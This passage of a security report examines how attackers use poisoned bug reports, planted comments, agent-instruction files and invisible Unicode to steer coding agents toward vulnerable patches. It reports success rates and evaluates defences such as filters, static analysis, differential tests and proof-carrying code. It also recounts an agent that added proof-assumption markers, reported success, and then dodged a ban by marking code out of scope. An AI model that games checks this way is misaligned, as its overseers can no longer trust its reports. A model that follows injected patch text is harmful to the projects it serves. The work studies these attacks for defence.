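### After the merge

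While a patch awaits a decision, everyone involved can know that it came from an untrusted source. After the merge, its lines are mixed in with the maintainers' code. Git records an author for each commit, but it has no field for whoever wrote the bug report that shaped the change. Unless the system keeps integrity labels on its files, the privileged agent will read any comment the attacker got into the patch as the project's own text in its next session.

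*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this *stored* prompt injection and divides it into four stages. Hostile text enters the system (injection), survives the end of the session (persistence), reaches a model again in a later session (incorporation) and changes what that model does (activation). The attacker does not need to be present for the last two stages or know what the later task will be.

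One study tested five models in simulated shopping, travel and finance jobs, where an agent could save notes and files between sessions. The whole attack chain succeeded in 41.9% of cases. Attacks that planted a false fact worked 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to redirect the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. Code comments are a natural place for false facts, such as a claim that another module already checks the path. In the simulations, the agent had to decide to save the hostile text and often did not, whereas merging a patch saves the text in the repository automatically.

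Whether text in a patch enters an agent's context depends on which file contains it. An agent reads a comment in the download module only when it works on that module. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of poisoned repositories, accordingly placed hostile text in a configuration file when the agent's task was to set up the project, and in a test file when the task involved tests.

Agent-instruction files reach the model far more reliably, because the agent's software loads them at the start of every session. Developers use these text files, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code and `AGENTS.md` for OpenAI's Codex, to record how the agent should work on the project. *Bad Memory* (2026) warns that such stored text can turn a temporary injection into a lasting compromise. Other files can also supply instructions. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Cline also reads rule files written for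 several other tools, and Google's Gemini CLI lets its instruction file include other files by reference.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, measured how much instruction files influence coding agents. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, for example `print` instead of a logging library. They then had Claude Code and Codex add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

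Xu and Wu argue that this happens because the software passes the instruction file to the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output to protect against prompt injection. If a hostile patch edited the instruction file, this training would help the attacker, because the model would give the edited text the same priority.

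The files in the experiment were outdated, not malicious, and an agent might well refuse an openly harmful instruction. Claude Code followed the file less than half the time when the convention concerned amounts of money, so the stakes may already make some difference. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal settings giving existing code priority over documentation, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices. The added sentence would help less against a hostile patch, which can change both the code and the instruction file.

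### Characters that people cannot see

Everything in the example patch is visible, but a patch can also contain invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible control characters for mixing left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. These change the order in which an editor displays the text around them, but compilers still read the characters in the order the file stores them.

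*Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson, uses this difference to write programs that don't do what they appear to do. Most programming languages reject control characters among their instructions but accept them inside comments and strings, where they can still rearrange how the whole line is displayed. In one of the paper's Python examples, the command that ends a function appears to be part of a comment, but Python runs it, so the function stops before the line that takes money out of a bank account. In a C example, a check for administrator rights looks like working code, but the compiler treats it as a comment. A patch for the download bug could use the same method to make a disabled folder check look as if it were still in force.

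The two researchers made working examples in twelve languages, and their threat model includes attackers who send pull requests. When they began telling vendors in 2021, GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket all displayed the deceptive version. Many code-hosting services, editors and compilers have since added warnings or blocked the characters.

A patch can also mislead reviewers with lookalike letters, which need no control characters. The Cyrillic letter Н looks like the Latin H, so two different functions can appear to share a name. In 2025 a contributor to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, tested his colleagues by submitting a large cleanup of some scripts in which he had replaced one letter of a web address with a lookalike. curl's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) reports that no reviewer or CI job noticed.

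Criminals have also hidden whole programs in invisible characters. The GlassWorm campaign placed malicious extensions for the VS Code editor in a public registry in October 2025, and Endor Labs' *How GlassWorm Exploited Unicode Shadows in VS Code Supply Chains* counts more than 35,000 downloads. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) reports at least 151 affected GitHub repositories from a second wave in March 2026. The hidden program was inside a string that looked empty, and a few visible lines of code decoded and ran it. The surrounding changes were ordinary bug fixes, version updates and documentation edits in each project's style. Makari suspects that the attackers used AI to write these changes or rewrote existing commits. Rewriting commits requires write access, so the campaign is better evidence of how well the code was hidden than of whether a stranger's patch would pass review.

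Language models can read some of this text. They receive the stored characters, so a reordered line does not deceive them as it does a person. But they may also find messages that no person can see. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions in invisible characters within simple quiz questions. Without help, the five models followed them at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code, the rate was up to 11%, and when the prompt also explained the encoding, the most susceptible models complied almost every time. An attacker who writes only the patch cannot add that explanation to the prompt, but could put it in a visible comment, where a reviewer might notice it.

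So far, few people seem to use invisible characters to give orders to agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* examined the README files of two million GitHub repositories and found invisible characters in 1,777 of them. Most were there for good reasons, such as emoji and Persian spelling, and only one file used them to instruct an agent. Attacks of any kind were rare, with 43 in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. But a README is displayed as a formatted page, which already hides ordinary HTML comments. Source code is displayed with its comments, so an attacker has more reason to use invisible characters there.

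MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, warns that preventive measures cannot easily stop invisible text. That seems too pessimistic for source code, because most projects have little need for invisible characters and a program can detect them.

### What would make a patch safe to exchange

JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, is safe in the limited sense that a program can read a JSON file from a stranger without running anything in it. A patch is safe in the same sense as long as programs only store, copy or display it. Once somebody applies it, its safety depends on who or what receives the result.

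A person reviewing the patch needs the text on the screen to match the text in the file. A project can ensure this fairly easily by rejecting invisible characters or displaying them as visible symbols.

A format is safe for a privileged language model only if it keeps the attacker's sentences out of the model's context, both when the patch arrives and in every later session. Typed fields meet this condition, but a patch meets it only as long as the agent never reads the changed files. Removing comments would leave the attacker fewer places to write text, but names and strings would remain.

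The condition for compilers and runtimes is the hardest to meet, because they carry out whatever the new code specifies. A list of permitted requests, like the one in OpenSSH's monitor, can't cover patches in general. A project could accept only very narrow changes, such as a new value for one setting, but most bug fixes would not qualify. To accept those, it needs evidence about what the changed program does. The example patch is valid Python in an expected file, with no hidden characters and no instructions to a model, but it still lets strangers read the server's files.

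## Patches that pass the tests and still add a weakness

A patch can still be unsafe after everything that could instruct an agent has been stripped from it. The download patch is harmful because of the lines it removes, and a model that was only trying to fix the reported bug could write it if the report blamed the folder check. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, tried something very similar on Django, a widely used Python web framework. They gave a repair agent a bug report claiming that a recent security fix made Django reject legitimate web pages. The agent deleted the fix, which restored the vulnerability.

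### What a passing test shows

A test checks whether the program gives the expected result for a chosen input. Suppose the download module has a test that requests `report.pdf`, and the quarantined model adds one that requests `annual%20report.pdf`. The hostile patch passes both tests, and so would a correct patch that kept the folder check. The two patches behave differently only when a requested name leads out of the folder, and neither test requests such a name.

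Developers mostly test the behaviour that users want. To test for a weakness, somebody first has to think of the unwanted behaviour. A test that requests a file from the parent folder would catch the example patch, but not every faulty check. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to confine file access by comparing paths as plain text. Such a comparison can reject the parent folder and still accept a neighbouring folder called `/srv/files-private`, because its path also begins with `/srv/files`.

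Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, express the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let P be the program after the patch, and let T be the project's tests, each a pair of an input x and an expected output y. The attacker looks for a bug report that leads to a patch with two properties:

- P(x) = y for every pair (x, y) in T.
- P(x\*) does something harmful for some input x\* that the attacker can supply.

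The conditions don't conflict as long as x\* is not among the tested inputs. T is finite and the possible filenames are practically unlimited, so such an input nearly always exists.

### Reports that ask for the weakness

Przymus and colleagues had DevStral, a small open model, write 51 misleading bug reports for five well-known Python projects, in most cases giving it relevant code from the project. SWE-agent, a leading repair agent in mid-2025, then worked on each report using Claude Sonnet 4. It produced a patch every time, and two security specialists judged that 46 of the 51 patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted. In 13 of those 46 cases, the attacker only wanted to waste effort, for example by adding a file with the digits of pi. Of the 38 attacks on security, 33 succeeded (87%).

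| Aim of the report | Reports | Aim achieved | No new test failures | Flagged before repair (o4-mini) | Flagged after repair (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a security fix | 14 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Add tests that attack the CI machine | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Waste effort | 13 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 51 | 46 | 35 | 24 | 30 |

The projects' own tests were best at catching patches that undid a security fix. Half of these patches clearly failed the tests, probably because the maintainers had added tests along with the original fixes. The tests caught none of the patches that attacked the CI machine, since a harmful test can still pass. At least 19 of the 38 patches that targeted security achieved their purpose without causing any new test failures.

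Filters designed to detect prompt injections or harmful requests caught few of the 51 reports. Meta's PromptGuard models flagged three, its Llama Guard models flagged none, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged five. A complaint about an annoying check doesn't look like either an injection or a harmful request. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked simply to look for anything suspicious, flagged 24 reports (47%). It also flagged three of 100 real issues from one of the projects, a tolerable rate of false alarms.

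After the repair, the researchers ran CodeQL, a *static analysis* tool, which examines code without running it. It flagged none of the patches. GitHub Copilot's automatic review raised a security concern about 30 of them (59%), but only one of these concerns appeared in a prominent comment. The rest were in low-confidence comments or notes on individual files, which a person would have to read and interpret. Using o4-mini before the repair and Copilot after it would have stopped 35 of the 51 attacks, including nine of the 14 attempts to undo a security fix.

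Each report cost about $0.0003 to generate, so an attacker can afford to fail often, while each repair attempt cost the defender about $0.87. The specialists thought a person who looked closely would have stopped most of the reports, although the requests to undo a security fix were harder to spot.

### Real bugs with a weakness attached

Chen and colleagues started from the real bugs in SWE-bench Lite, so that the patch would do something useful and pass the tests. For each bug, a language model wrote a report that kept the original description and added false technical evidence that the repair also needed a certain piece of insecure code. This code would run only on a special input that the tests did not contain. If the resulting patch left the code out or never called it, the model revised the report, up to ten times.

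The researchers tested twelve combinations of three repair agents and five models from the Claude and Gemini families. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the tests. They counted it as vulnerable if Bandit, another static-analysis tool, found the insecure code and other parts of the program called that code. Between 71% and 91% of the correct patches were vulnerable, depending on the combination.

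The 91% figure is for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11% of the bugs, so about 10% of all tasks ended with a patch that was both correct and vulnerable. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 was more dangerous because it fixed more bugs. Under attack, it fixed 45% of them, and 87% of those fixes were vulnerable, which amounts to 39% of all tasks. Without the attack it fixed 46%, so the attack was almost undetectable from the test results.

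Code that looks vulnerable is not always exploitable, so the researchers tested the patches with inputs designed to make the insecure code run a harmless command. These inputs worked on 10% to 73% of the correct patches, and on 45% of those from SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are minimums because other inputs might have worked on more patches.

Chen and colleagues also tried four defences:

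- A *perplexity filter* rejects text that a language model finds hard to predict, which can catch the gibberish used in some attacks. It did worse than guessing here, because a language model had blended the false evidence smoothly into each report.
- A harmful-content filter flagged practically none of the reports, which contained nothing offensive or openly dangerous.
- Rephrasing each report before the agent read it reduced the vulnerable share of correct patches from 80% to 76% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 74% to 73% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A faithful paraphrase preserves the false requirement.
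- Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, told attacks from harmless cases 60% to 71% of the time, where guessing would have been right half the time.

The judge was the only defence that considered what the report and the patch were for, and the only one that helped noticeably.

### Newer models and newer attacks

*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the attack by Chen and colleagues on three newer models: GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R. This time, only about 20% to 28% of the patches that passed the tests were vulnerable. The comparison with the earlier results is rough because the new study used 100 of the tasks, had to reconstruct many of the reports and did not tailor them to the new models.

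They then wrote 750 new reports, based on 150 real bugs and five kinds of weakness, including path traversal. They kept a report once it had produced the intended weakness with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the three newer models, 48.5% to 54.0% of all attempts produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the weakness. That is 74% to 83% of the patches that passed the tests, about the same share as a year earlier. The newer models resisted the old reports better, but an attacker can write new ones.

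Better models may be easier to exploit this way, because they follow detailed requirements more reliably. Trad and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 206 reports that had worked on all three other models, and it produced a test-passing, vulnerable patch for 85.4% of them. These were the most effective attacks, so its rate across all 750 reports would be lower, but it would still be 23% even if Opus 4.5 produced no such patch for the other 544.

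These results also show how little a passed test reveals about the report behind the patch. The agents produced test-passing patches for 64% to 73% of the hostile reports and for 55% to 76% of the original ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds of hostile after a pass = odds of hostile before × P(pass | hostile) / P(pass | genuine).

For the three models, the last ratio is between 0.95 and 1.15, so the tests filter out failed repairs but leave the proportion of attacks almost unchanged. If one report in a hundred is hostile, about one in a hundred test-passing patches comes from a hostile report.

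Trad and colleagues also had models judge each case from the report, the patch and the static analysis findings. The models were right 66% of the time on average, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 76% of the time. When the models missed an attack, they had usually accepted the insecure code as part of an ordinary repair or feature.

In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler, single-attempt attack, adding a few lines of plausible developer advice to a real bug report. Advice to record more detail for debugging, which would expose sensitive data, worked 40.7% of the time with GPT-5 mini in the agent OpenHands. Advice to use programming techniques widely known to be dangerous worked much less often. With another model, Kimi-K2, the debugging advice worked 54.2% of the time, and a reminder to write secure code reduced this to 43.3%. The model's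 rate without an attack was 0.8%.

In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues gave Kimi-K2 the hostile report but replaced all its intermediate steps with those from a clean run. The final patch still contained the weakness 47.5% of the time. A privileged agent or maintainer therefore can't conclude that a patch is safe from a harmless-looking record of the quarantined model's work.

An attacker can also spread the weakness over several requests. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) contains 199 sequences of three routine-looking tickets that together create a security hole. Nine coding agents, including ones running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, left an exploitable program in 53% to 86% of cases and refused only twice. When the researchers openly asked four of these agents for the same weakness, the agents mostly refused or wrote a secure version, and at most 20.4% of the results were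 vulnerable. The models could recognise the weakness when it was named, but had little reason to look for it when the work was split into separate tickets.

Steinberg and Gal considered an insider who can add tickets to a company's work queue. They also kept only the sequences that looked plausible, so their rates do not apply to tickets in general. On a public project, though, a stranger can easily file three issues, and each resulting patch might be harmless by itself and pass every test.

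### When the same model writes the tests

Programmers usually add a test when they fix a bug, and a quarantined model can do the same. If an attacker controls the model, the attacker chooses both the patch and the new tests, so passing those tests is no evidence that the patch is safe. Przymus and colleagues point out that attackers can also use bug reports to target existing test files and CI settings. The maintainers' tests therefore remain useful only if the project runs its own copies, which the patch cannot change.

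A model that is honest but misled will put the attacker's claim into the test. Suppose the attacker's report says users should be able to download a logo stored one level above the download folder. The model removes the check that limits downloads to that folder and adds a test that requests the logo. The test passes because the weakness is there. It also helps keep the weakness in place, since a maintainer who restores the check will see the test fail and may conclude that the check broke a feature.

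Even without an attacker, a model that overlooks a danger while writing code will probably overlook it while writing tests. Bai and colleagues studied 170 insecure repairs that passed the available functional checks. The repairs came from seven agent systems, some of which divided the work among several roles. All seven ran GPT-4o-mini, an older model. In one path traversal task, the planner left out the requirement that file access stay inside a safe folder, the programmer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result after checking only that it did what the task required.

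The systems also tended to make the same mistakes. In 63% of the 170 cases, at least three systems left the same type of weakness in the same task. The shared tasks and prompts may account for some of this, so the study does not prove that the model was the cause. But the overlap is still a reason to doubt that tests written by a patch's author, or by another copy of the same model, are an independent check.

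### How much insecure code is ordinary

Models also write insecure code when nobody is attacking them, so a weakness in a patch does not prove that the bug report was hostile. Peng and colleagues found weaknesses in 4.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's correct patches for unaltered SWE-bench reports, and in 6.0% of Qwen3-Coder's. The rates of over 70% in the strongest attacks are far above this baseline.

The baseline is much higher in code that has to guard against misuse. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a set of 186 programming tasks from real projects. Each asks for a feature that a human programmer originally implemented with a vulnerability. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another, based on the later security fix, checks whether it is safe. Each task has an average of 67 functionality tests and 3.5 security tests.

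| Agent and model | Works | Works and passes the security tests | Share of working solutions that fail them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | 28.5% | 69% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |

The first row is from Zhao and colleagues, and the second is from *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026). The third is an April 2026 result from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which uses a modified version of the same tasks. Endor Labs discounts solutions if the agent found the original fix, such as in the project's history, instead of working it out.

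Security has improved more slowly than functionality. GPT-5.4 produced working but insecure code in about 65% of all tasks, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4, because many more of GPT-5.4's solutions worked. Security tests can show that a weakness is present, but a solution that passes them may still have that weakness or a different one, as Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*.

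The gap between 5% and 70% comes mostly from the choice of tasks. SWE-bench contains ordinary bugs, whereas every SusVibes task comes from a place where a programmer has already made a security mistake. The download bug resembles a SusVibes task, because the function that needs fixing also protects the file system. An attacker could exploit this by finding a real bug in sensitive code, reporting it accurately and waiting for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Because the report would be accurate, no filter could tell it from one filed in good faith.

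The baseline also depends on the code already in the repository. Sun and colleagues had agents complete missing functions at 20 places in C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred. Each project had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety checks and one in which it did not. The task was otherwise identical, and nobody was attacking the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code without the known error 91% of the time in the secure version and 42% in the insecure one. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average difference was 35 percentage points.

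When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the weakness about 70% of the time. When asked instead to explain the weakness, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. The study did not include deliberately planted weaknesses, but Sun and colleagues note that an attack that planted them would use the same mechanism. If a project accepts the hostile download patch, an agent that later writes an upload function may copy the patch's unguarded handling of filenames, even though the second request came from a trusted maintainer.

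## What can be established about a patch without a language model

No program can correctly tell, for every possible patch, whether the patched code is safe. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The download function illustrates the reason. Suppose a checker could always determine whether such a function will ever open a file outside its folder. For any program Q that only does arithmetic, we can write a function that runs Q and then opens a file outside the folder. This function opens that file exactly when Q finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether Q finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that for every Q.

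Rice's theorem still allows many checks on a patch. It applies only to questions about behaviour, so a program can answer any simple question about the patch's text, such as whether it adds a symbolic link. Even for behaviour, the theorem only rules out a checker that answers correctly for all programs. A checker can be right about many programs if it may answer "don't know" about the rest, and a project can reject any patch that gets that answer. Some languages are also so restricted that questions about behaviour become easy to answer.

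The theorem also assumes that somebody has stated the property. The maintainers of the download application want users to get their files and nobody to get anything else. They probably also want much more that they have never written down, and a checker cannot test for any of that.

### Rules about the form of a patch

The cheapest checks need no understanding of what the code does. The example patch would pass all of them:

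| Check | What it keeps out | Effect on the download patch |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on size and on which files may change | Edits to build scripts, CI settings and agent-instruction files | Accepts it: five changed lines in one ordinary file |
| No symbolic links, binary content or mode changes | Redirected paths, unreadable additions, new executable files | Accepts it |
| Reprinting the code without comments | Messages in comments, misleading layout | Removes the comment about browsers and accepts the rest |
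| Only ordinary characters in added lines | Invisible text, reordered lines, foreign lookalike letters | Accepts it |
| No new dependencies, network calls or process launches | Outside libraries, and many ways to send data out or start other programs | Accepts it |

Rules about files work best when they list what a patch may change. A rule that permits changes only to Python files under `app/` also blocks future agent instruction files with new names, which a rule against `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` would miss. GitHub's system for running agents in CI also protects certain files.

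To remove comments reliably, a program has to parse the code. The parser builds a *syntax tree*, which records the statements and expressions but not the comments or spacing. Another program then prints the tree as code. If a file has the same tree before and after a patch, the patch changed only comments or layout. Reprinting a whole file would also delete the maintainers' own comments, so a project might strip only those that the patch adds.

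If a project reprints a patch and then uses only the reprinted version, the scanner, the reviewer and Python also all receive the same text. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) makes a comparison to network security that helps explain this advantage. In 1998 Ptacek and Newsham showed that attackers could slip past a network monitor that interpreted traffic differently from the computer it protected. Later systems rewrote ambiguous traffic before the monitor read it, as a project can do with a patch by reprinting it before the scanner reads it.

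The simplest rule for characters is to accept only the 95 printable ones in ASCII, the basic English character set, plus tabs and line breaks. This blocks the characters that reorder lines in *Trojan Source*, the invisible ones that hide GlassWorm's programs, and the Cyrillic letter in curl's test. It also rejects contributors' names with accents and translated messages that use other characters, so many projects would need exceptions for particular files.

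New dependencies are easy to detect if the project lists them all in one place. Network calls and process launches are harder to detect. A program can search the syntax tree for the usual functions, but Python code can also look up a function by a name it assembles at run time. The patch could also call one of the project's own functions that already uses the network. Detecting these cases depends on the patch's behaviour rather than just its text, so Rice's theorem applies.

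### Following data through the program

*Data-flow analysis* is a form of static analysis that traces values from a *source*, where a stranger's input enters the program, to a *sink*, where it could do damage. In the example, the source is the filename in the web request and the sink is the call that opens the file. The tool's rules can also list checks that make a value safe. The patch lets filenames reach the sink without the folder check they all passed before, and a tool with a suitable rule would report this. Data-flow analysis is the first check in the sequence that could reject the example patch.

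Whether a static analysis tool finds a weakness in a patch depends on its rules and approximations. If the tool cannot determine which function a call will reach, it can assume the worst and raise false alarms, or ignore the call and miss real weaknesses. CodeQL, which analyses data flow, flagged none of the 51 patches in the experiment by Przymus and colleagues.

A scanner can also miss a weakness before any analysis starts. Evron examined 12 open-source security scanners and found 13 kinds of steps at which they can lose a real vulnerability. Most of the scanners use a language model, but these steps are ordinary code. For example, several scanners choose files by their extension, although Python will run a file that has none. Another links a call to a function only if the number of arguments matches exactly, so it loses track of data when a function has optional arguments.

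When another scanner checks a proposed change, it selects only the files that Git lists as added, edited, renamed or copied. Suppose the folder check were a plug-in in a separate file, which the application loads if the file exists. A hostile patch could delete that file, and the scanner would select neither the deleted check nor the unchanged download module that depended on it.

In one of Evron's demonstrations, six scanners dropped the same vulnerable file before their models could read it, and five of them did not report this. The maintainers fixed many of these problems before publication. Evron recommends recording "not analyzed" as a separate result from "clean". A project that uses a scanner to screen patches should reject a patch if the scan produces a warning or is incomplete.

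### Markers that switch a checker off

Many static-analysis tools let programmers silence a false alarm by putting a special comment on the line. This is convenient when the tool's users wrote the code, but in a stranger's patch it lets an attacker silence warnings about their own code. Evron's principle is that text in scanned code is "data and never an instruction".

Several of the scanners let text in the code under review turn off their checks. Cisco's ai-deep-sast ran the analysis tool Semgrep with suppression comments enabled. Adding such a comment to a dangerous line removed the warning, and the report did not count suppressed warnings. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review skipped all changes to a file if any line contained a label for machine-generated code, even if the label was false. An agent that falls for prompt injection makes the same mistake, but these scanners made it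 in steps that involve no language model.

Semgrep has an option that makes it ignore suppression comments, and removing comments before the scan has the same effect. Neither covers suppression markers built into the programming language, or settings files in the repository that tell a tool which folders to skip. The project should therefore load these settings from its own trusted copy and reject patches that add new markers.

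Even an agent with no attacker behind it may use these markers. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes coding agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada for which a tool can prove facts about the code. When one agent could not prove some of the required facts, it added a marker telling the tool to assume them, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began marking sections of code as outside the tool's scope. A complete ban on that second marker was impractical because the tool cannot analyse some code, such as the code for network connections. A project can apply a stricter rule to untrusted patches by keeping its existing exemptions and letting no patch add new ones.

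### Comparing old and new behaviour

A project can also run the old and new versions on the same inputs and look at the differences. Suppose the maintainers have saved a day's requests to the download application:

| Requested name | Old version | Hostile patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `report.pdf` | Path to the file | Same path | Same path |
| `annual%20report.pdf` | Path containing `%20` | Path containing a space | Path containing a space |
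| A name that leads to the parent folder | Error | Path outside the download folder | Error |

The last row exposes the hostile patch only if somebody made such a request that day. That is quite likely on a public server, where strangers often probe for this weakness. A more careful attacker could write code that misbehaves only on an input that no log contains, as in the attacks by Chen and colleagues.

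Generated inputs can fill some of the gaps. *DiffTestGen* (2026) presents a system that writes tests for the changed code, and these tests exposed differences in 78.2% of 463 pull requests. A language model writes the tests, but an ordinary program can run them and compare the results. The system also measures how much of the changed code the tests reach in both the old and new versions. Covering the old version matters for patches like the example, where the damage comes from deleted lines, because a test generator given only the new version would have no folder check to target.

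A difference is not necessarily an error, and the second row of the table differs because the patch fixed the bug. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) explains that a difference provides the strongest evidence when the program should accept the input and the requirements determine the right answer. Otherwise, the comparison can reject a good alternative. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) filters generated tests by the expected difference, keeping only those that fail on the unpatched code. Such a test can confirm that the patch changed something, but it can't show what else the patch changed.

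To automate the decision, the maintainers have to state which differences they will accept. They could require, for example, that every request the folder check used to reject still produces an error. The hostile patch breaks this rule in the last row. A comparison can test the rule only on the inputs it runs, while a proof can cover every possible input.

### Proof-carrying code

The property that the folder check protects is short enough to write in one line:

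for every name s, `download_path(s)` either raises an error or returns a path inside `ROOT`.

Nobody can prove this about the hostile patch, because it is false. A correct patch could come with a proof, which the maintainers could verify without trusting whoever wrote it. They would still have to assume that nobody rearranges the folders after the check and before the application opens the file.

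This is the idea of *proof-carrying code*. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied it to programs that users want to run inside an operating system's *kernel*, the core that controls the whole machine. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the general method:

1. The recipient publishes a *safety policy*. It lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each, such as which parts of memory a program may read. It also states what will be true when the program starts and what must be true when it ends.
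2. The producer writes the program and marks each loop with an *invariant*, a statement that holds every time the loop repeats.
3. A fixed procedure turns the program, its invariants and the policy into one logical formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
4. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
5. The recipient computes the formula again from the program it received, and a small checker confirms that the proof proves this formula.
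6. The recipient runs the program, as often as it likes, without further checks.

The procedure in the third step works backwards through the program. Suppose instruction i loads the contents of memory address a into register d, a storage slot in the processor. Its condition is

VCᵢ = readable(a) ∧ VCᵢ₊₁[d := memory(a)].

In words, the policy must allow the program to read address a, and the condition for the next instruction must hold once d contains the loaded value. If a program reads a forbidden address, its formula contains a false claim, so the producer cannot prove the formula.

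Because the recipient computes the formula itself, an attacker cannot substitute a valid proof about some other, harmless program. Changing the program or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the changed program is safe too. The method therefore requires neither signatures nor trust in the author, which suits a patch from a quarantined model that an attacker may control.

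Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it is very hard. Necula estimated that a simple implementation of the checking rules takes a couple of pages of code. *Packet filters* are small programs that select network traffic inside the kernel. In a test, proof-carrying filters ran ten times faster than filters written in BPF, a restricted language that the kernel interpreted with checks at every step.

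Necula doubted that the proof search would scale to realistically sized programs and hoped that compilers would one day produce the proofs. Language models now do much of this work. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, with some human guidance, wrote a substantial proof that one step of a compiler is correct. The proof checker's guarantee is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

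### The eBPF verifier and WebAssembly

Linux now uses eBPF, a successor of BPF, and its kernel checks each program before running it, normally without requiring a proof from the user. According to the kernel documentation, *eBPF verifier*, the kernel's *verifier* simulates the program along its possible paths and tracks the type and range of every value. For example, a program must compare its position in a network packet with the packet's end before reading from it. It may also call only the kernel functions permitted for that type of program.

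This is possible because eBPF is so restricted, and because the verifier may reject safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first is n bytes long, and the second starts right after it and has at most 800 − n bytes, so they always fit. But the verifier tracks the second record's start and length separately. Each could be anything from 0 to 800, so it calculates that the record might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

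In November 2025, Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed that Linux accept proofs in such cases, under a design named BCF. Let P be the condition for reaching the doubtful instruction and C the condition for its safety. The kernel sends the user the formula

P ∧ ¬C,

which describes a run that reaches the instruction and breaks the safety condition. If the user returns a valid proof that no values satisfy the formula, the kernel accepts the step. For the two records, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

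The security of this arrangement depends on the checker, which in BCF is about five thousand lines of C. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps it accepted the user's conclusion without checking anything. The team used such bugs to forge proofs that would let unsafe programs into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid arguments, and is about 1.3 times as fast. The proof still relies on the compiler and on the part of the kernel that writes the formula. A proposal at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) would replace general proofs with a restricted certificate language designed for eBPF.

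WebAssembly, a low-level format for programs that run in browsers and elsewhere, relies more on confinement than on proof. According to WebAssembly's *Security*, a module must declare in advance every function it can call, and it can affect the outside world only through functions that the host provides. If the host provides no network function, the module has no network access, however its author disguises the code. This solves the problem that made network calls hard to detect in Python.

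If the download module ran this way and the host gave it only a function for opening files in the download folder, the hostile patch could remove the folder check without exposing the server's passwords. But the sandbox would not make the module correct. According to WebAssembly's documentation, a module can still overwrite its own data, leak information through timing or have race conditions.

Proof-carrying code, the eBPF verifier and WebAssembly enforce limits on what a program may do, but a program can stay within those limits and still be hostile. If the download folder holds invoices for many customers, a patch could send each customer somebody else's invoice without accessing any file outside the folder. A version of `download_path` that rejects every request would also satisfy the one-line property above. To exclude such patches, somebody has to state what the program should do as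 well as what it must not do.

### Patches that arrive with proofs

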